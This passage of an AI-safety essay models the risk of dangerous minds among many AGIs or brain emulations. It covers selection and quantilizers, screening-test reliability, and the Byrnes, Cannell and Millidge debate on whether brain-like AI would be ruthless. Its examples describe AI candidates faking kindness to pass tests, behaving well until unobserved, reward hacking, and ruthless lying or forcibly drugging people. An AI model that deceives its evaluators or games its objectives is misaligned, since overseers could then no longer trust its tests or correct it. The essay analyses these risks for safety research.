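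The comparison reverses for any harm that one mind can do alone. If a single dangerous mind could release an engineered virus before anyone stopped it, a thousand independent minds would be the worse choice, because they would almost certainly include at least one dangerous mind. A thousand copies of one mind would be dangerous only 1 per cent of the time. Variety is therefore safer only where the good minds can restrain the bad ones, so people who recommend a diverse population of AGIs are assuming that defence is possible.

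### Minds that are partly alike

Most real cases would fall between strangers and copies. Let ρ be the correlation between any two minds in whether they are dangerous, from 0 for independent minds to 1 for perfect copies. The variance of the dangerous share is then

p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second term in the brackets shrinks as N grows, because individual differences average out in a large population, but the first term stays the same. With a thousand minds and p at 1 per cent, the standard deviation of the dangerous share is 0.3 percentage points when ρ is 0, 3.2 points when ρ is 0.1, and 9.9 points when ρ is 1.

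The formula also gives the number of independent minds whose average would have the same variance. This number approaches 1/ρ as the population grows. At a correlation of 0.1, averaging over a billion minds reduces the effect of bad luck no more than averaging over ten independent ones.

Such a correlation could easily arise without any copying. A team might train a thousand machines separately but give them all the same reward function, which has a one in ten chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each machine has a one in ten chance of becoming dangerous, and if it isn't, none of them will. Each machine's overall chance is still 1 per cent, and ρ is about 0.09. The team has a nine in ten chance of getting no dangerous machines and a one in ten chance of getting about a hundred. Rival companies that borrowed one another's methods would have the same problem to a lesser degree.

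### What could make copies diverge

Copies of a mind are identical only at the start. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", scanned human brains that run as software. He points out that a new copy has the same memories and mental habits as the original but gathers its own experiences from then on. Identical twins raised together differ in callousness, but copies of an adult mind should start out much more alike than twins, because they would also share every memory up to the moment of copying. A copy that spent years haggling with hostile suppliers might still end up unlike one that spent them nursing patients.

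Divergence lowers ρ, which helps if the original was dangerous. If the original was safe, divergence creates new chances for something to go wrong, and safety tests on the original gradually stop applying to its copies. Developers who trusted their tests would want to prevent divergence. They could do so by letting each copy work for a short time, then deleting it and replacing it with a fresh copy of the same saved state, as Shulman (2010) explains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of such copies, and none would drift from the original's loyalties. Shulman notes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Resetting preserves whatever character the original had, so it is a sensible precaution only if developers chose the original very well.

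He also describes a use of copies that keeps some independence. Two governments that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams, each made up of copies from both sides' lineages, and any member could raise the alarm. The correlation might be close to 1 within a lineage but could be low across lineages, so each side's copies would check the other's. The same idea would apply to a company that had its AGI audited by a separately built one rather than by a copy, which would have little independence from the original.

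Dangerous copies might also cooperate better than dangerous strangers. Unrelated psychopaths want different things and have little reason to trust one another, whereas copies that all wanted the same state of the world could work towards it together. Shulman expects groups of copies to develop whose members would die for a common aim. But copies of a purely selfish mind might cheat one another as readily as anyone else, because each would want things for itself. Shulman thinks even a self-centred emulation would care about all its descendants, and so would try to train them to care about each other. The worst case is therefore probably a mind that is ruthless towards outsiders and devoted to a cause, unlike the usual picture of a psychopath.

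### Choosing the ablest candidate

So far we have assumed that the mind is drawn at random. A company would instead make several candidates and copy those that did best at some task, perhaps writing software or closing sales.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 candidates, of whom 100 are dangerous, and keeps the best 500. In the worst case, those 500 include all 100 dangerous candidates, and the dangerous share rises from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. In general, if a fraction p of the candidates are dangerous and the developer keeps a fraction q, the dangerous share can rise to at most p/q, because selection can remove safe candidates but can't add dangerous ones. Once q is as small as p, the limit reaches 100 per cent. In this example, a developer who kept only the best 100 could, as far as this arithmetic goes, end up with only dangerous candidates.

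Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same inequality in 2015 to propose a more cautious kind of AI. A maximiser searches for the action with the highest expected score, which may be a bizarre one that scores well only because the designers forgot to penalise it. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that picking from the top tenth causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as picking from the whole distribution, and picking from the top hundredth at most 100 times as much.

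Discarding everything outside the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so the expected value of any hidden cost also rises by a factor of at most 1/q. If the actions are minds, and the cost is 1 for a dangerous mind and 0 for a safe one, this gives the p/q limit. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. A method that made some action more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if all of the hidden cost lay in that action.

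A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of candidates, whereas the company would probably take the single best one. With 10,000 candidates, that makes q one in ten thousand, which is too small for the quantilizer's guarantee to be of any use.

Repeated selection also weakens the limit. Keeping the top twentieth in each of two rounds gives a q of 1/400. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the situations that quantilizers handle poorly, and Shulman describes a way of improving emulations that would consist almost entirely of repeated selection. Developers would give thousands of copies different kinds of education, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Even if they kept half each time, ten generations would multiply the limit by about a thousand.

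*When to use quantilization* compares this compromise with always taking the best-scoring option and with imitating the original distribution. Quantilizing does best when hidden losses can be huge but hidden gains can't. If hidden losses have a known ceiling, the developer may as well take the top scorer. If both hidden losses and hidden gains can be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. The essay mentions brain emulation as one way to imitate.

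Choosing a mind for a position of great power looks most like the last case, since its unmeasured qualities could do enormous good or harm. That seems to favour a random draw over selecting for talent. However, the guarantee for imitation depends on the original distribution being acceptable, and a random draw from humanity could still pick someone from the 1 per cent.

### Whether callous people come out on top

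The p/q limit is a worst case. How close a developer comes to it depends on whether dangerous candidates tend to score well on what the developer measures, and research on human careers offers some evidence about this.

Landay, Harms and Crede (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined data from 92 samples to find out whether people with psychopathic tendencies become leaders and whether they lead well. Such people were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective as leaders. They were clearly worse at transformational leadership, which means inspiring subordinates and helping them develop. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and were rated slightly more effective, while women with the same tendencies were rated less effective and were no more likely to become leaders.

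Marcus Credé, one of the researchers, said there is no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite (Iowa State University, 2018). His colleagues Landay and Harms still found the result worrying, and wrote in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that organisations are failing to screen out such people, at least among men. Both views are reasonable. The effect is weak, but a good selection process would produce a clear effect in the opposite direction.

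The link may also depend on who chooses the leader. According to *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, an earlier meta-analysis found that psychopathy correlated with the number of leadership positions a person had held but not with peers' ratings of informal leadership. Perhaps colleagues notice things that a promotion committee misses. Landay recommends asking a manager's peers and subordinates before promoting the manager, instead of relying on quarterly results.

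Selection for intelligence looks a little safer. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* pooled 152 estimates covering 34,253 people and found a correlation of about −0.08 between psychopathy and intelligence, so psychopaths are very slightly less intelligent than average. Hervey Cleckley, by contrast, described them as having good intelligence, and popular accounts often make them masterminds. The study found a stronger correlation of −0.32 when it combined raw data from seven samples, but these included only 966 people, most of whom had high psychopathy scores.

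Suppose psychopathy and the selection measure both follow bell curves, the most psychopathic 1 per cent of candidates count as dangerous, and the developer keeps the top 5 per cent on that measure. A correlation of 0.1, about what researchers usually call "weak", would raise the dangerous share from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. The correlation for intelligence would lower it to about 0.65 per cent. Both are far below the 20 per cent that the limit allows.

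This is reassuring about human careers, but the negative correlation between psychopathy and intelligence comes from the impulsive and law-breaking side of psychopathy. The manipulative side, which includes superficial charm and a grand view of oneself, had no relation to intelligence. A developer who selected for intelligence would therefore tend to remove reckless candidates but keep manipulative ones at their original rate, and the manipulative ones would be harder to catch.

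A developer's own measure could also reward callousness far more directly than a career does. If candidates compete at negotiation and bluffing helps them win, or if they are scored on how much customers spend, the best performers could include many with no qualms about misleading people. An executive's colleagues may discover a lie and object, but an automated contest might have nobody to do that.

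### What a screening test can do

The obvious remedy is to test the candidates for callousness as well as ability. Two numbers describe such a test. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous candidates it catches, and its specificity is the share of safe candidates it lets through. Take a fairly good test, with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and give it to 10,000 candidates:

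| | Dangerous | Safe | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Rejected | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Passed | 20 | 8,910 | 0.22% |

The risk among candidates who pass is less than a quarter of what it was before screening. More than nine in ten of the rejected candidates were safe. Rejecting that many safe human applicants would be gravely unjust, but discarding that many safe prototypes might be acceptable.

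Suppose instead that the dangerous candidates know which answers the developers want and give them. They then pass as often as the safe ones, 90 per cent of the time. Ninety dangerous and 8,910 safe candidates get through, so the dangerous share is still 1 per cent, and the developers are more confident without being any safer. The share could even rise if callous candidates are better at tests than nervous, honest ones.

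A fairly good test does not undo a bad selection rule either. If selection for ability has already raised the share of dangerous candidates to 20 per cent, the same test lowers it to about 5 per cent, which is still five times the risk of drawing a mind at random without testing it. A second test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but very little if both tests missed the same candidates, as two interviews about ethics probably would.

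The performance of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in courts and prisons gives a realistic idea of how good such tests are. Researchers use an intraclass correlation to measure how well its assessors agree. It is 1 when two assessors always give the same person the same score and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. *Predicting Institutional Violence* cites a correlation of 0.87 for research projects, but a range from 0.45 to 0.92 for ordinary practice.

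Most of the evidence from practice on whether assessors agree is discouraging. Edens, Cox and colleagues (2015), in *How reliable are Psychopathy Checklist-Revised scores in Canadian criminal trials?*, found 102 cases in which at least two assessors had scored the same person. Agreement was 0.59, and only 0.46 where the offence was not sexual. Miller, Kimonis and colleagues, in *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings*, found agreement of 0.60 on the checklist, the lowest of the three instruments they examined. In *PCL-R Demonstrates Inadequate Field Reliability and Validity*, 74 psychiatric patients had one score from prison files and another from hospital files, and agreement between the two scores was 0.42.

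Disagreement of this size could easily change a verdict. The checklist's manual gives a standard error of 2.9 points on its 40-point scale. If scores have a standard deviation of about 8 points, as they do in the seven samples with raw data on intelligence, agreement of 0.87 produces that error, but agreement of 0.59 produces an error of about 5 points. With a 5-point error, someone who should score 26 would quite often score above the usual cut-off of 30, and someone who should score 34 would quite often score below it.

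Dåderman and Hellström (2018) measured agreement of 0.89 in a working forensic psychiatric service, so poor agreement isn't inevitable. The result suggests that conditions and training matter a lot.

Assessors' loyalties also matter. Meeks, Turner and colleagues (2009), in *Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings*, compared evaluators hired by opposing sides to assess the same offender. Agreement on the checklist was 0.42, and the scores often differed in the direction that favoured the side paying the evaluator. The effect seemed weaker for the Static-99, which relies mainly on recorded facts such as age and past convictions. An AGI company's own evaluators would be under similar pressure, with far more money at stake, and the AGI would have no criminal record for them to consult.

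Agreement between assessors is also only the first requirement, since two of them can agree because the same charming person has fooled both.

People testing a machine would have some advantages that prison psychologists lack. Shulman suggests putting copies of an emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspecting the software directly. Each copy would start from the same saved state and remember none of the earlier tests, so it couldn't learn what the examiners wanted. If a mind resisted 3,000 staged temptations without one failure, its examiners could be 95 per cent confident that it would give in to fewer than one in a thousand temptations of that kind, which would be far better evidence than we have about any person.

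A mind that gave in to just under one in a thousand temptations might still not be good enough for mass copying. If a million copies each met one such temptation a day, nearly a thousand would give in every day. Examiners could also test only the temptations they had thought of, and a mind that recognised a test could behave well until it met a real temptation.

### Pope's case for variation

People differ enormously in how much they care about others. Quintin Pope, who co-developed shard theory, regards this as good news because it lets one pick the most caring. Doing so from a large sample applies selection pressure to whatever produces caring.

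Pope measures selection pressure in bits. Each bit halves the field of candidates, so ten bits leave one in 1,024. He argues that only about 10 bits separate a median person from the most caring person in a thousand, far less than a deliberate engineering effort could apply. He also argues that if human kindness were already near its limit, people would all be about equally kind. The wide variation suggests that the underlying causes of kindness could be pushed a good deal further.

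Hanson similarly expects employers of emulations to want workers who vary little in productivity but trainees who vary a lot, since they can copy the best trainee and drop the others. Variation that would be a danger to someone who had to accept any candidate becomes useful when they can compare candidates before choosing.

The benefit of selection depends on how accurately the developer can measure kindness. If kindness follows a bell curve, the kindest of 1,000 people will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. But nobody can observe kindness directly, so the developer chooses the person with the highest score on some test. If the test has a correlation of r with true kindness, that person's expected kindness is r times their score, with both measured in standard deviations from average. With r at 0.5, the top scorer among 1,000 people is expected to be only about 1.6 standard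 deviations kinder than average.

| Number of candidates | Winner's kindness with a perfect test | Winner's kindness with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

Choosing from a thousand candidates with a mediocre test therefore works about as well as choosing from ten with a perfect one. Improving the test is usually a better use of effort than adding candidates, especially for a team with only a handful of prototypes.

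A correlation of 0.5 is not too pessimistic a guess. No score can correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. That ceiling is 0.77 for the checklist in the Canadian trials and 0.65 for opposing experts, and neither figure accounts for candidates who fool everyone. Social value orientation correlated at only about 0.3 with cooperation in games, which would put the top scorer among a thousand candidates just one standard deviation above average.

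Even so, the result supports Pope's argument more than it first appears to. A mind 1.6 standard deviations above average is kinder than about 95 per cent of people. The winner has roughly a 3 per cent chance of being less kind than average, but if the test's errors follow a bell curve, the chance that it is among the most callous 1 per cent of people is only a few in a million. Selecting for kindness with a noisy test would therefore be very effective at avoiding the worst outcomes.

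This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that a test's errors follow a bell curve, as if they were all accidents like a bad night's sleep or a misread question. Such accidents are almost never large enough to give a callous candidate the top score, but deception easily can. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand is callous but imitates perfect kindness well enough to outscore every honest candidate. A group of 1,000 will contain at least one of these impostors 63 per cent of the time, and whenever it does, an impostor wins. A developer who chose a candidate at random would get an impostor 0.1 per cent of the time. The p/q limit applies here to selection for *kindness*, because the developer has in fact selected for looking kind.

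Pope's argument therefore works well against ordinary error but badly against candidates who understand the test. Such impostors become a bigger problem as the developer selects harder, because a perfect score helps them little when half the candidates pass and a great deal when only the winner does. A developer could instead require several good qualities and then choose at random among the best tenth, as a quantilizer does. This would give up some kindness but protect much better against fakes.

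He also replies that he meant selection among people only to show how much room there is. He actually aims to find out what makes some people unusually caring and then strengthen it. People who give up meat for the animals' sake show that a mind can care about creatures with no power over it, so something must produce that concern. Finding the cause would avoid the need for examiners to detect impostors, but nobody yet understands the mechanism well enough to do this.

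### Choosing a person to emulate

Whole brain emulation would literally draw minds from the human population, because somebody would have to choose which people to scan. Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive while other AI was less than halfway to human ability. AI has since gone well past that point without any emulations, so his book is now more useful as a worked example than as a forecast.

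He expects competition among emulations to become intense by the time about a thousand people have been scanned. All the copies of one person form a "clan", and most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a single clan might have billions or even trillions of members.

A thousand people out of about six billion adults is too small a fraction for the p/q limit to constrain how many of them could be dangerous. If 1 per cent of adults were dangerous, there would be about sixty million of them, far more than the thousand places. The outcome depends on which qualities get a person chosen. Hanson thinks productive emulations would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, which would favour kinder people than average. But he also compares them to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic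 champions, and the research on leadership gives little reason to think that such competition removes callous people.

Economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that this selection undermines the method of Hanson's book. Hanson often predicts that emulations will do something because people usually do it. Caplan asked why developers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked group wouldn't pick the most robot-like people they could find. In another post on Econlib (2016), he added that humans would at first control which brains were copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke up, and that most emulations would probably be slaves in all but name. Caplan's objection to Hanson's method also applies to anyone who hopes to predict a humanlike mind from the human average, because a median person is a poor guide to a mind chosen for being unusual.

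Docile minds would do whatever their owners wanted, so their safety would depend on the owners' character. A callous person who badly wanted to be copied a billion times would also have a strong reason to seem docile.

The candidates would presumably also be volunteers, which adds a selection step that nobody designs. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the first volunteers would be people willing to die, or to risk dying, in exchange for a huge number of successors. Some might be generous, like people who give a kidney to a stranger, and others might want power or immortality. Shulman thinks the best candidates would be productive, have suitable values and hold a relaxed view of personal identity, since their copies would have to accept deletion. He gives the example of a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times. Such devotion would make her copies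 reliable, but fanatics also have it.

Emulation still has one advantage over building a mind from a reward function, which is that other people have known the original person. Her former subordinates and ex-spouses know how she treated them when she had power over them, and they would be much harder to fool than an examiner with a questionnaire.

A thousand clans of equal size would also restore some of the safety of independent minds. If the clans were unrelated, about ten would be dangerous and the rest could restrain them. This protection would disappear quickly if one clan outgrew the others. If one clan made up half the population and the other 999 shared the rest equally, the variance of the dangerous share would be the same as for four independent minds.

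## Where an engineered brain-like AGI would land

A thousand scanned people would still be people, so what we know about people would apply to them, at least at the start. If engineers instead build a mind from a learning algorithm and a reward function, its values might not be drawn from the human distribution. They could land near the human median, in one of the tails, or outside the human range. Researchers disagree about which is likely, mostly because they disagree about how much human kindness an intelligent machine would pick up without anyone designing it in.

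### Nobody is average in everything

The median is easy to define for a single trait such as generosity, where half of all people are above it and half are below. But a mind has many traits, and someone near the median on one is usually well away from it on several others.

In the classic demonstration, *The "Average Man"?*, Gilbert Daniels (1952) looked for an average man among 4,063 US airmen, using ten body measurements. He counted a man as near average on a measurement if it fell within a band around the mean that held roughly a quarter of the men. For height, 1,055 men qualified, and 302 of those also had a near-average chest. Two men remained after nine measurements, and none after ten. In *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022) applied an updated version of his method to two other databases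 and called Daniels's finding profound yet simple.

If the ten measurements had been unrelated, Daniels could have expected about 0.004 men who were average on all ten among his four thousand. But tall men tend to have long arms, which probably explains why two of the men were average on as many measurements as they were. The main dimensions of personality are less closely correlated than height and sleeve length, so people who are average on all of them should be even rarer than men who are average on every body measurement.

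Staying inside the human range is easier than staying near the middle, but the chances multiply in the same way. If a mind has probability p of being in range on each of n independent traits, its probability of being in range on all of them is pⁿ. With p at 95 per cent, that is 60 per cent for ten traits, 36 per cent for twenty and 8 per cent for fifty. To be 95 per cent sure of all twenty traits, builders would need to be 99.7 per cent sure of each one.

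Real traits aren't independent, because one faulty drive could affect sympathy, guilt and loyalty together. This makes a mind more likely to fall within the human range on every trait. But a mind that falls outside the range on one trait will probably do so on several.

The calculation can also make an ordinary person look alien. If "range" means the middle 95 per cent of people on each trait, a random person has only a 36 per cent chance of being in range on all twenty independent traits. The range used here includes even the rarest people, so every human is inside it by definition, and an AGI outside it would differ from all of them. How much that matters depends on the trait. An AGI with an inhuman fascination with prime numbers might be harmless, but one that was ordinary in nineteen respects and felt nothing for other people would not be. "Near the median" is therefore useful only as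 a claim about the traits that govern how a mind treats people.

### Three kinds of drive

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to land outside the human range unless its builders work hard to prevent it. His first reason concerns what programmers would probably put in the reward function. In *Two subsystems* he sorts the possible innate drives into three categories.

| Category | Examples | In people? | In an AGI by default? |
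|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, a pull towards human speech and activity | Yes | Yes |
| B: human but optional | Compassion, guilt, sense of fairness, disgust, hunger | Usually | No |
| C: never seen in nature | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes |

Byrnes is least certain about what belongs in Category A. He includes curiosity because a learner that seldom receives a reward has little reason to explore. Programs that learned by reinforcement made hardly any progress in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* until researchers gave them something like curiosity. It may be necessary only early in training, since a machine that already knows a lot will look for information because it is useful. Byrnes adds an interest in people and technology because a machine that was only curious might study the shapes of clouds forever.

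Category C drives are the obvious ones for a programmer to write. Someone who wants an AI to make money will reward it when the bank balance goes up. Byrnes thinks this would work well for a while and then fail catastrophically once the AI was clever enough to borrow money or break into the bank's computers.

Category B is the difficult one because nobody knows how the brain implements compassion, and a team can reach AGI without finding out. Researchers who want publications and high benchmark scores will therefore combine a humanlike learning system with drives from categories A and C, and think about B later if at all. They could produce an alien mind this way without intending to.

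Byrnes cites people he calls high-functioning sociopaths as an existence proof that general intelligence does not require Category B. He also mentions people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. All have general intelligence, but their social drives differ greatly. The pooled studies support him, since they found almost no relation between psychopathy and intelligence.

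Byrnes acknowledges a limit to the proof. He thinks sociopaths do have some social instincts, because they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. Their existence therefore shows that a mind can be intelligent with very little compassion, but not that a mind with no social drives at all could become intelligent.

The comparison with psychopaths also blurs the difference between being at the extreme of the human range and being outside it. A callous man gets hungry and bored, dislikes pain, and usually wants money, sex or admiration. Other people can bargain with him or threaten him because they share those wants. A machine with drives only from A and C would share almost none of them, so it would resemble a psychopath in little besides its indifference. Psychiatrists' and prison officers' knowledge of callous people would be of limited help in dealing with it.

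### Why ruthlessness might be the default

Byrnes made a broader argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. By "ruthless" he means that the AI is willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, with no concern for who lives or dies. He presents the argument as a conversation with an optimist, who objects that nearly every mind we have ever met, human or language model, is nothing like that.

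Byrnes rejects this appeal to a base rate. He replies that minds aren't all drawn from a single distribution, so one can't reason about a "random" mind without asking what process produced it. AI algorithms differ from one another far more than people do.

He then asks how a machine could run a company for years or found a new science. Random actions would practically never achieve such things, so the machine needs some way to find the right ones. He thinks only two ways work in practice. The machine could imitate people who already know what to do, or it could be consequentialist, meaning that it has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will bring about what it prefers. Planning algorithms and reinforcement learning both do the latter, and a brain-like AGI would use both.

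A search of that kind looks for whatever scores highest, by any available means. Even a mild aim like "it's good if the human is happy" turns into maximising the probability that the human is happy, and forcibly drugging them is one way to do that. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes cites the experience of people who worked with such algorithms before language models became dominant, and a 2020 DeepMind collection of programs that exploited flaws in their scoring. In one well-known case, a simulated boat circled to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race.

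People also plan and learn from reward, and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes's explanation is that evolution specifically gave them social instincts. Human decency shows that an agent that plans and learns from reward can avoid being ruthless, but it doesn't show that the learning algorithm alone is enough. Byrnes doesn't object to ruthless search in a program that plays chess or designs chips.

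The argument is strong on compassion, since there is little reason to expect concern for other people's welfare to appear if nothing in the objective involves it. It is weaker on how single-minded the machine would be. The boat had one score to maximise, whereas a brain-like AGI would have several drives and would only estimate, from experience, what satisfies them. Many people with little compassion are impulsive and inconsistent, and few pursue one goal to the end. An AGI could likewise be indifferent to people without being a perfect maximiser. This is only slightly reassuring, because an indifferent machine much more capable than people could do great harm while pursuing several goals.

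### Human drives in an unfamiliar mind

Even if the builders add social instincts, Byrnes expects the AGI to be far outside the human range in at least some respects, because its upbringing will be strange and its copy of the human drives will be incomplete. He suggests that the realistic hope is to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of human social behaviour.

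An incomplete copy is the most obvious way to get an AGI in the callous tail of human variation. If the missing fifth of the behaviour included remorse, and the copied part included ambition, the AGI could resemble existing people who are ambitious but feel no remorse. Competition could also favour callousness, since Byrnes expects pressure to replace generous AGIs with selfish ones that win more often.

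The AGI might also be much more intelligent than any human. Byrnes gives the example of one with ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human skull, and says he doesn't know whether this would change its motivations. He sees no clear link between intelligence and goodness in people. Emmy Noether was a great mathematician and by all appearances a good person, while William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, was very clever and, in Byrnes's opinion, contemptible. Even if clever people were kinder on average, nobody could safely extend the trend to a mind ten times larger.

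A faithfully copied human drive could also respond to the wrong things, leading the machine to treat people as no human does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes that people recognise one another through innate detectors for faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch, and that these determine who receives sympathy. Relatives reliably receive it and bacteria reliably don't, but people disagree about flies. A machine with different senses might ignore human suffering as completely as we ignore that of bacteria, or spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

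Some writers think that resemblance to a brain makes matters worse. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* ranks machines that copy most of their workings from the brain below both scanned brains and more cleanly designed AI, because they lack the faithful copy of human values that a scanned brain would have and the clean design that might allow firm guarantees. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises a similar worry and extends it to scanned brains, since a moral person's emulation would have different abilities and surroundings and might not stay moral. But the ranking depends on someone being able to obtain those guarantees for a cleaner design. The review also reports an argument that it will probably be hard to prove anything about any type of AGI, in which case a brain-like machine's lack of a clean design is less of a disadvantage than it seems.

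### The case for landing among people

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks an AGI would have far more in common with us. Commenting on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, he called the fear of anthropomorphising AI a blind spot. He argued that an AGI is by definition an artificial system that thinks, and that almost all other thinking systems are human. He also argued that people who expected AI to resemble the brain had predicted the success of deep learning better than those who didn't.

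He developed the idea in a long exchange with Byrnes. On his account, a few general drives explain most human behaviour, chiefly curiosity and empowerment, the drive to gain control over what happens next. A standard definition measures an agent's empowerment by the most information its actions can carry about the future:

E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the state of the world afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them. The agent chooses its mix of actions to make I as large as possible. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Someone who can bring about eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, while a prisoner whose actions make no difference to the outcome has none.

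Cannell thinks that infants learn to control their limbs in this way. They then discover that their parents' beliefs and moods affect them a great deal, try to control those too, and so come to want status. An AGI would need the same general drives, because real-world situations seldom come with a score. It would also take its longer-term goals from human culture, since it would have no reason to reinvent what people developed over thousands of years. He concludes that its values would mostly fall within the wide human range, though not necessarily near the middle.

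Byrnes doubts that a few general drives can explain so much behavior. He pointed out that newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is useless to both at that age. Cannell answered that a bat's arms are built for flapping, so the same general drive produces different movements. Byrnes also observed that people take revenge even when it ruins everything else they want, which is hard to explain if revenge is a learned means to power. He added that if people wanted status only because it is useful for almost any goal, they should not differ genetically in how much they want it. Cannell reasonably replied that genes could set the strength of the general drives.

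Their remaining agreement matters more for the forecast. Cannell accepts that altruism has its own innate machinery, which is probably fragile and which designers would have to include. He says that curiosity and empowerment alone would be completely unsafe. A mind devoted to gaining control over everything around it would be recognisably human, and history has plenty of examples. So even if Cannell is right that an AGI would land within the human range, that would not make it safe.

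Cannell and Byrnes also agree that programmers could write a drive no human has, such as one for a growing bank balance. Cannell thinks this would obviously end in disaster, and Byrnes replies that it is obvious only to people like the two of them. Byrnes also recommends distrusting any argument from human likeness that works only for typical people and fails for psychopaths or people with autism.

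David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly made a more cautious case in 2017. They argued that reasoning from human nature is a mistake with most kinds of AI but is appropriate, and even crucial, for a brain-like one. Its builders could use what we know about human drives to anticipate dangers and plan its training. They also suggested that drives promoting social interaction may be essential to developing cognitive abilities.

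If they are right, part of Byrnes's Category B belongs in Category A. A machine that took no interest in company might never learn enough from people to become generally intelligent, so its builders would have to make it sociable to make it work. Psychopaths are not a counterexample, because they do take an interest in people. But someone can want company without caring about the people who provide it, as a con man does. Language models have also learned to use language extremely well by predicting text, with no social drive. This weakens the suggestion for AI in general, though perhaps not for a machine that has to learn as a child does.

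One of the four has since changed his mind and now thinks a brain-like AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because those instincts are so hard to reverse-engineer. He also thinks people aren't reliably good outside the societies that keep them in check. Many people who weren't psychopaths took part in slavery and genocide, because they came to believe convenient falsehoods about their victims or because they feared for their families. A mind near the human median would have the same weaknesses.

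### Whether empathy comes free

AI researcher Beren Millidge most directly challenges the claim that compassion must be added deliberately. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that basic empathy is a side effect of the way mammals learn. An animal can't try everything to find out what is rewarding, so its brain learns to predict reward from its picture of the world. Because that picture represents similar events in similar ways, whoever they happen to, a brain that has learned to predict that its own pain is bad will tend to treat another's pain as bad too.

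In a toy example of this mechanism, an event has three features, each present or absent: "pain", "mine" and "someone else's". The predictor sums the weights of the features present. All weights start at zero, and training spreads each correction equally over the features present. The learner's own pain has a true reward of −1, so after enough painful experiences the weights for "pain" and "mine" will both be −0.5. The predictor now gives someone else's pain a value of −0.5, although it was trained only on the learner's own pain.

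Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that such empathy would disappear almost at once. In the toy example, seeing somebody else in pain doesn't hurt, so the true reward is 0 and the prediction of −0.5 is an error. Training on both the learner's own pain and other people's moves the weights to about −0.33 for "pain", −0.67 for "mine" and +0.33 for "someone else's". The prediction is still −1 for the learner's own pain but is now 0 for another person's.

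Byrnes's own example is tofu, which looks like feta. An adult who likes tofu doesn't therefore like feta, because the brain easily learns different feelings about similar things. It can also easily tell eating tofu from watching a friend eat it. Byrnes allows that a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing somebody else get one. He also thinks the overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others may contribute to human social instincts. But something must then stop the brain from learning to feel differently about the two, and engineers would need to know what that is.

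Millidge answered that people often do lose empathy with repeated exposure. He suggested that when they keep it, the brain may pass the signal to another mechanism that supplies a real reward, positive or negative depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. This concedes much of Byrnes's point, since Byrnes says such a mechanism has to be added. They still disagree about how much evolution had to build, but neither has shown that a reward predictor alone would keep an agent kind.

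Another possibility is that nothing corrects the overlap because it isn't a mistake in some environments. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that when individuals depend heavily on one another, someone else's well-being does predict one's own. Byrnes doubts that concern learned this way would last once the dependence ended. He gave up his childhood bedtime, hobbies and religious practices when his situation changed, and he sees no reason why concern for his parents' mood should have survived financial independence if it was only a useful habit.

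Some experimental evidence counts against him here. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* describes four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, which tested whether people could learn to associate someone else's happiness with their own winnings. According to a summary by USC Dornsife, where the psychologists work, participants came to care more about a person whose joy had coincided with their own rewards, and the effect continued after the rewards stopped. However, the effect was subtle, and an online experiment gives people little time to unlearn an association. The participants also already had human social instincts, which may be what allowed the association to form. The result suggests a promising way to train a machine that has such instincts, but we can't infer from it what would happen in a machine without them.

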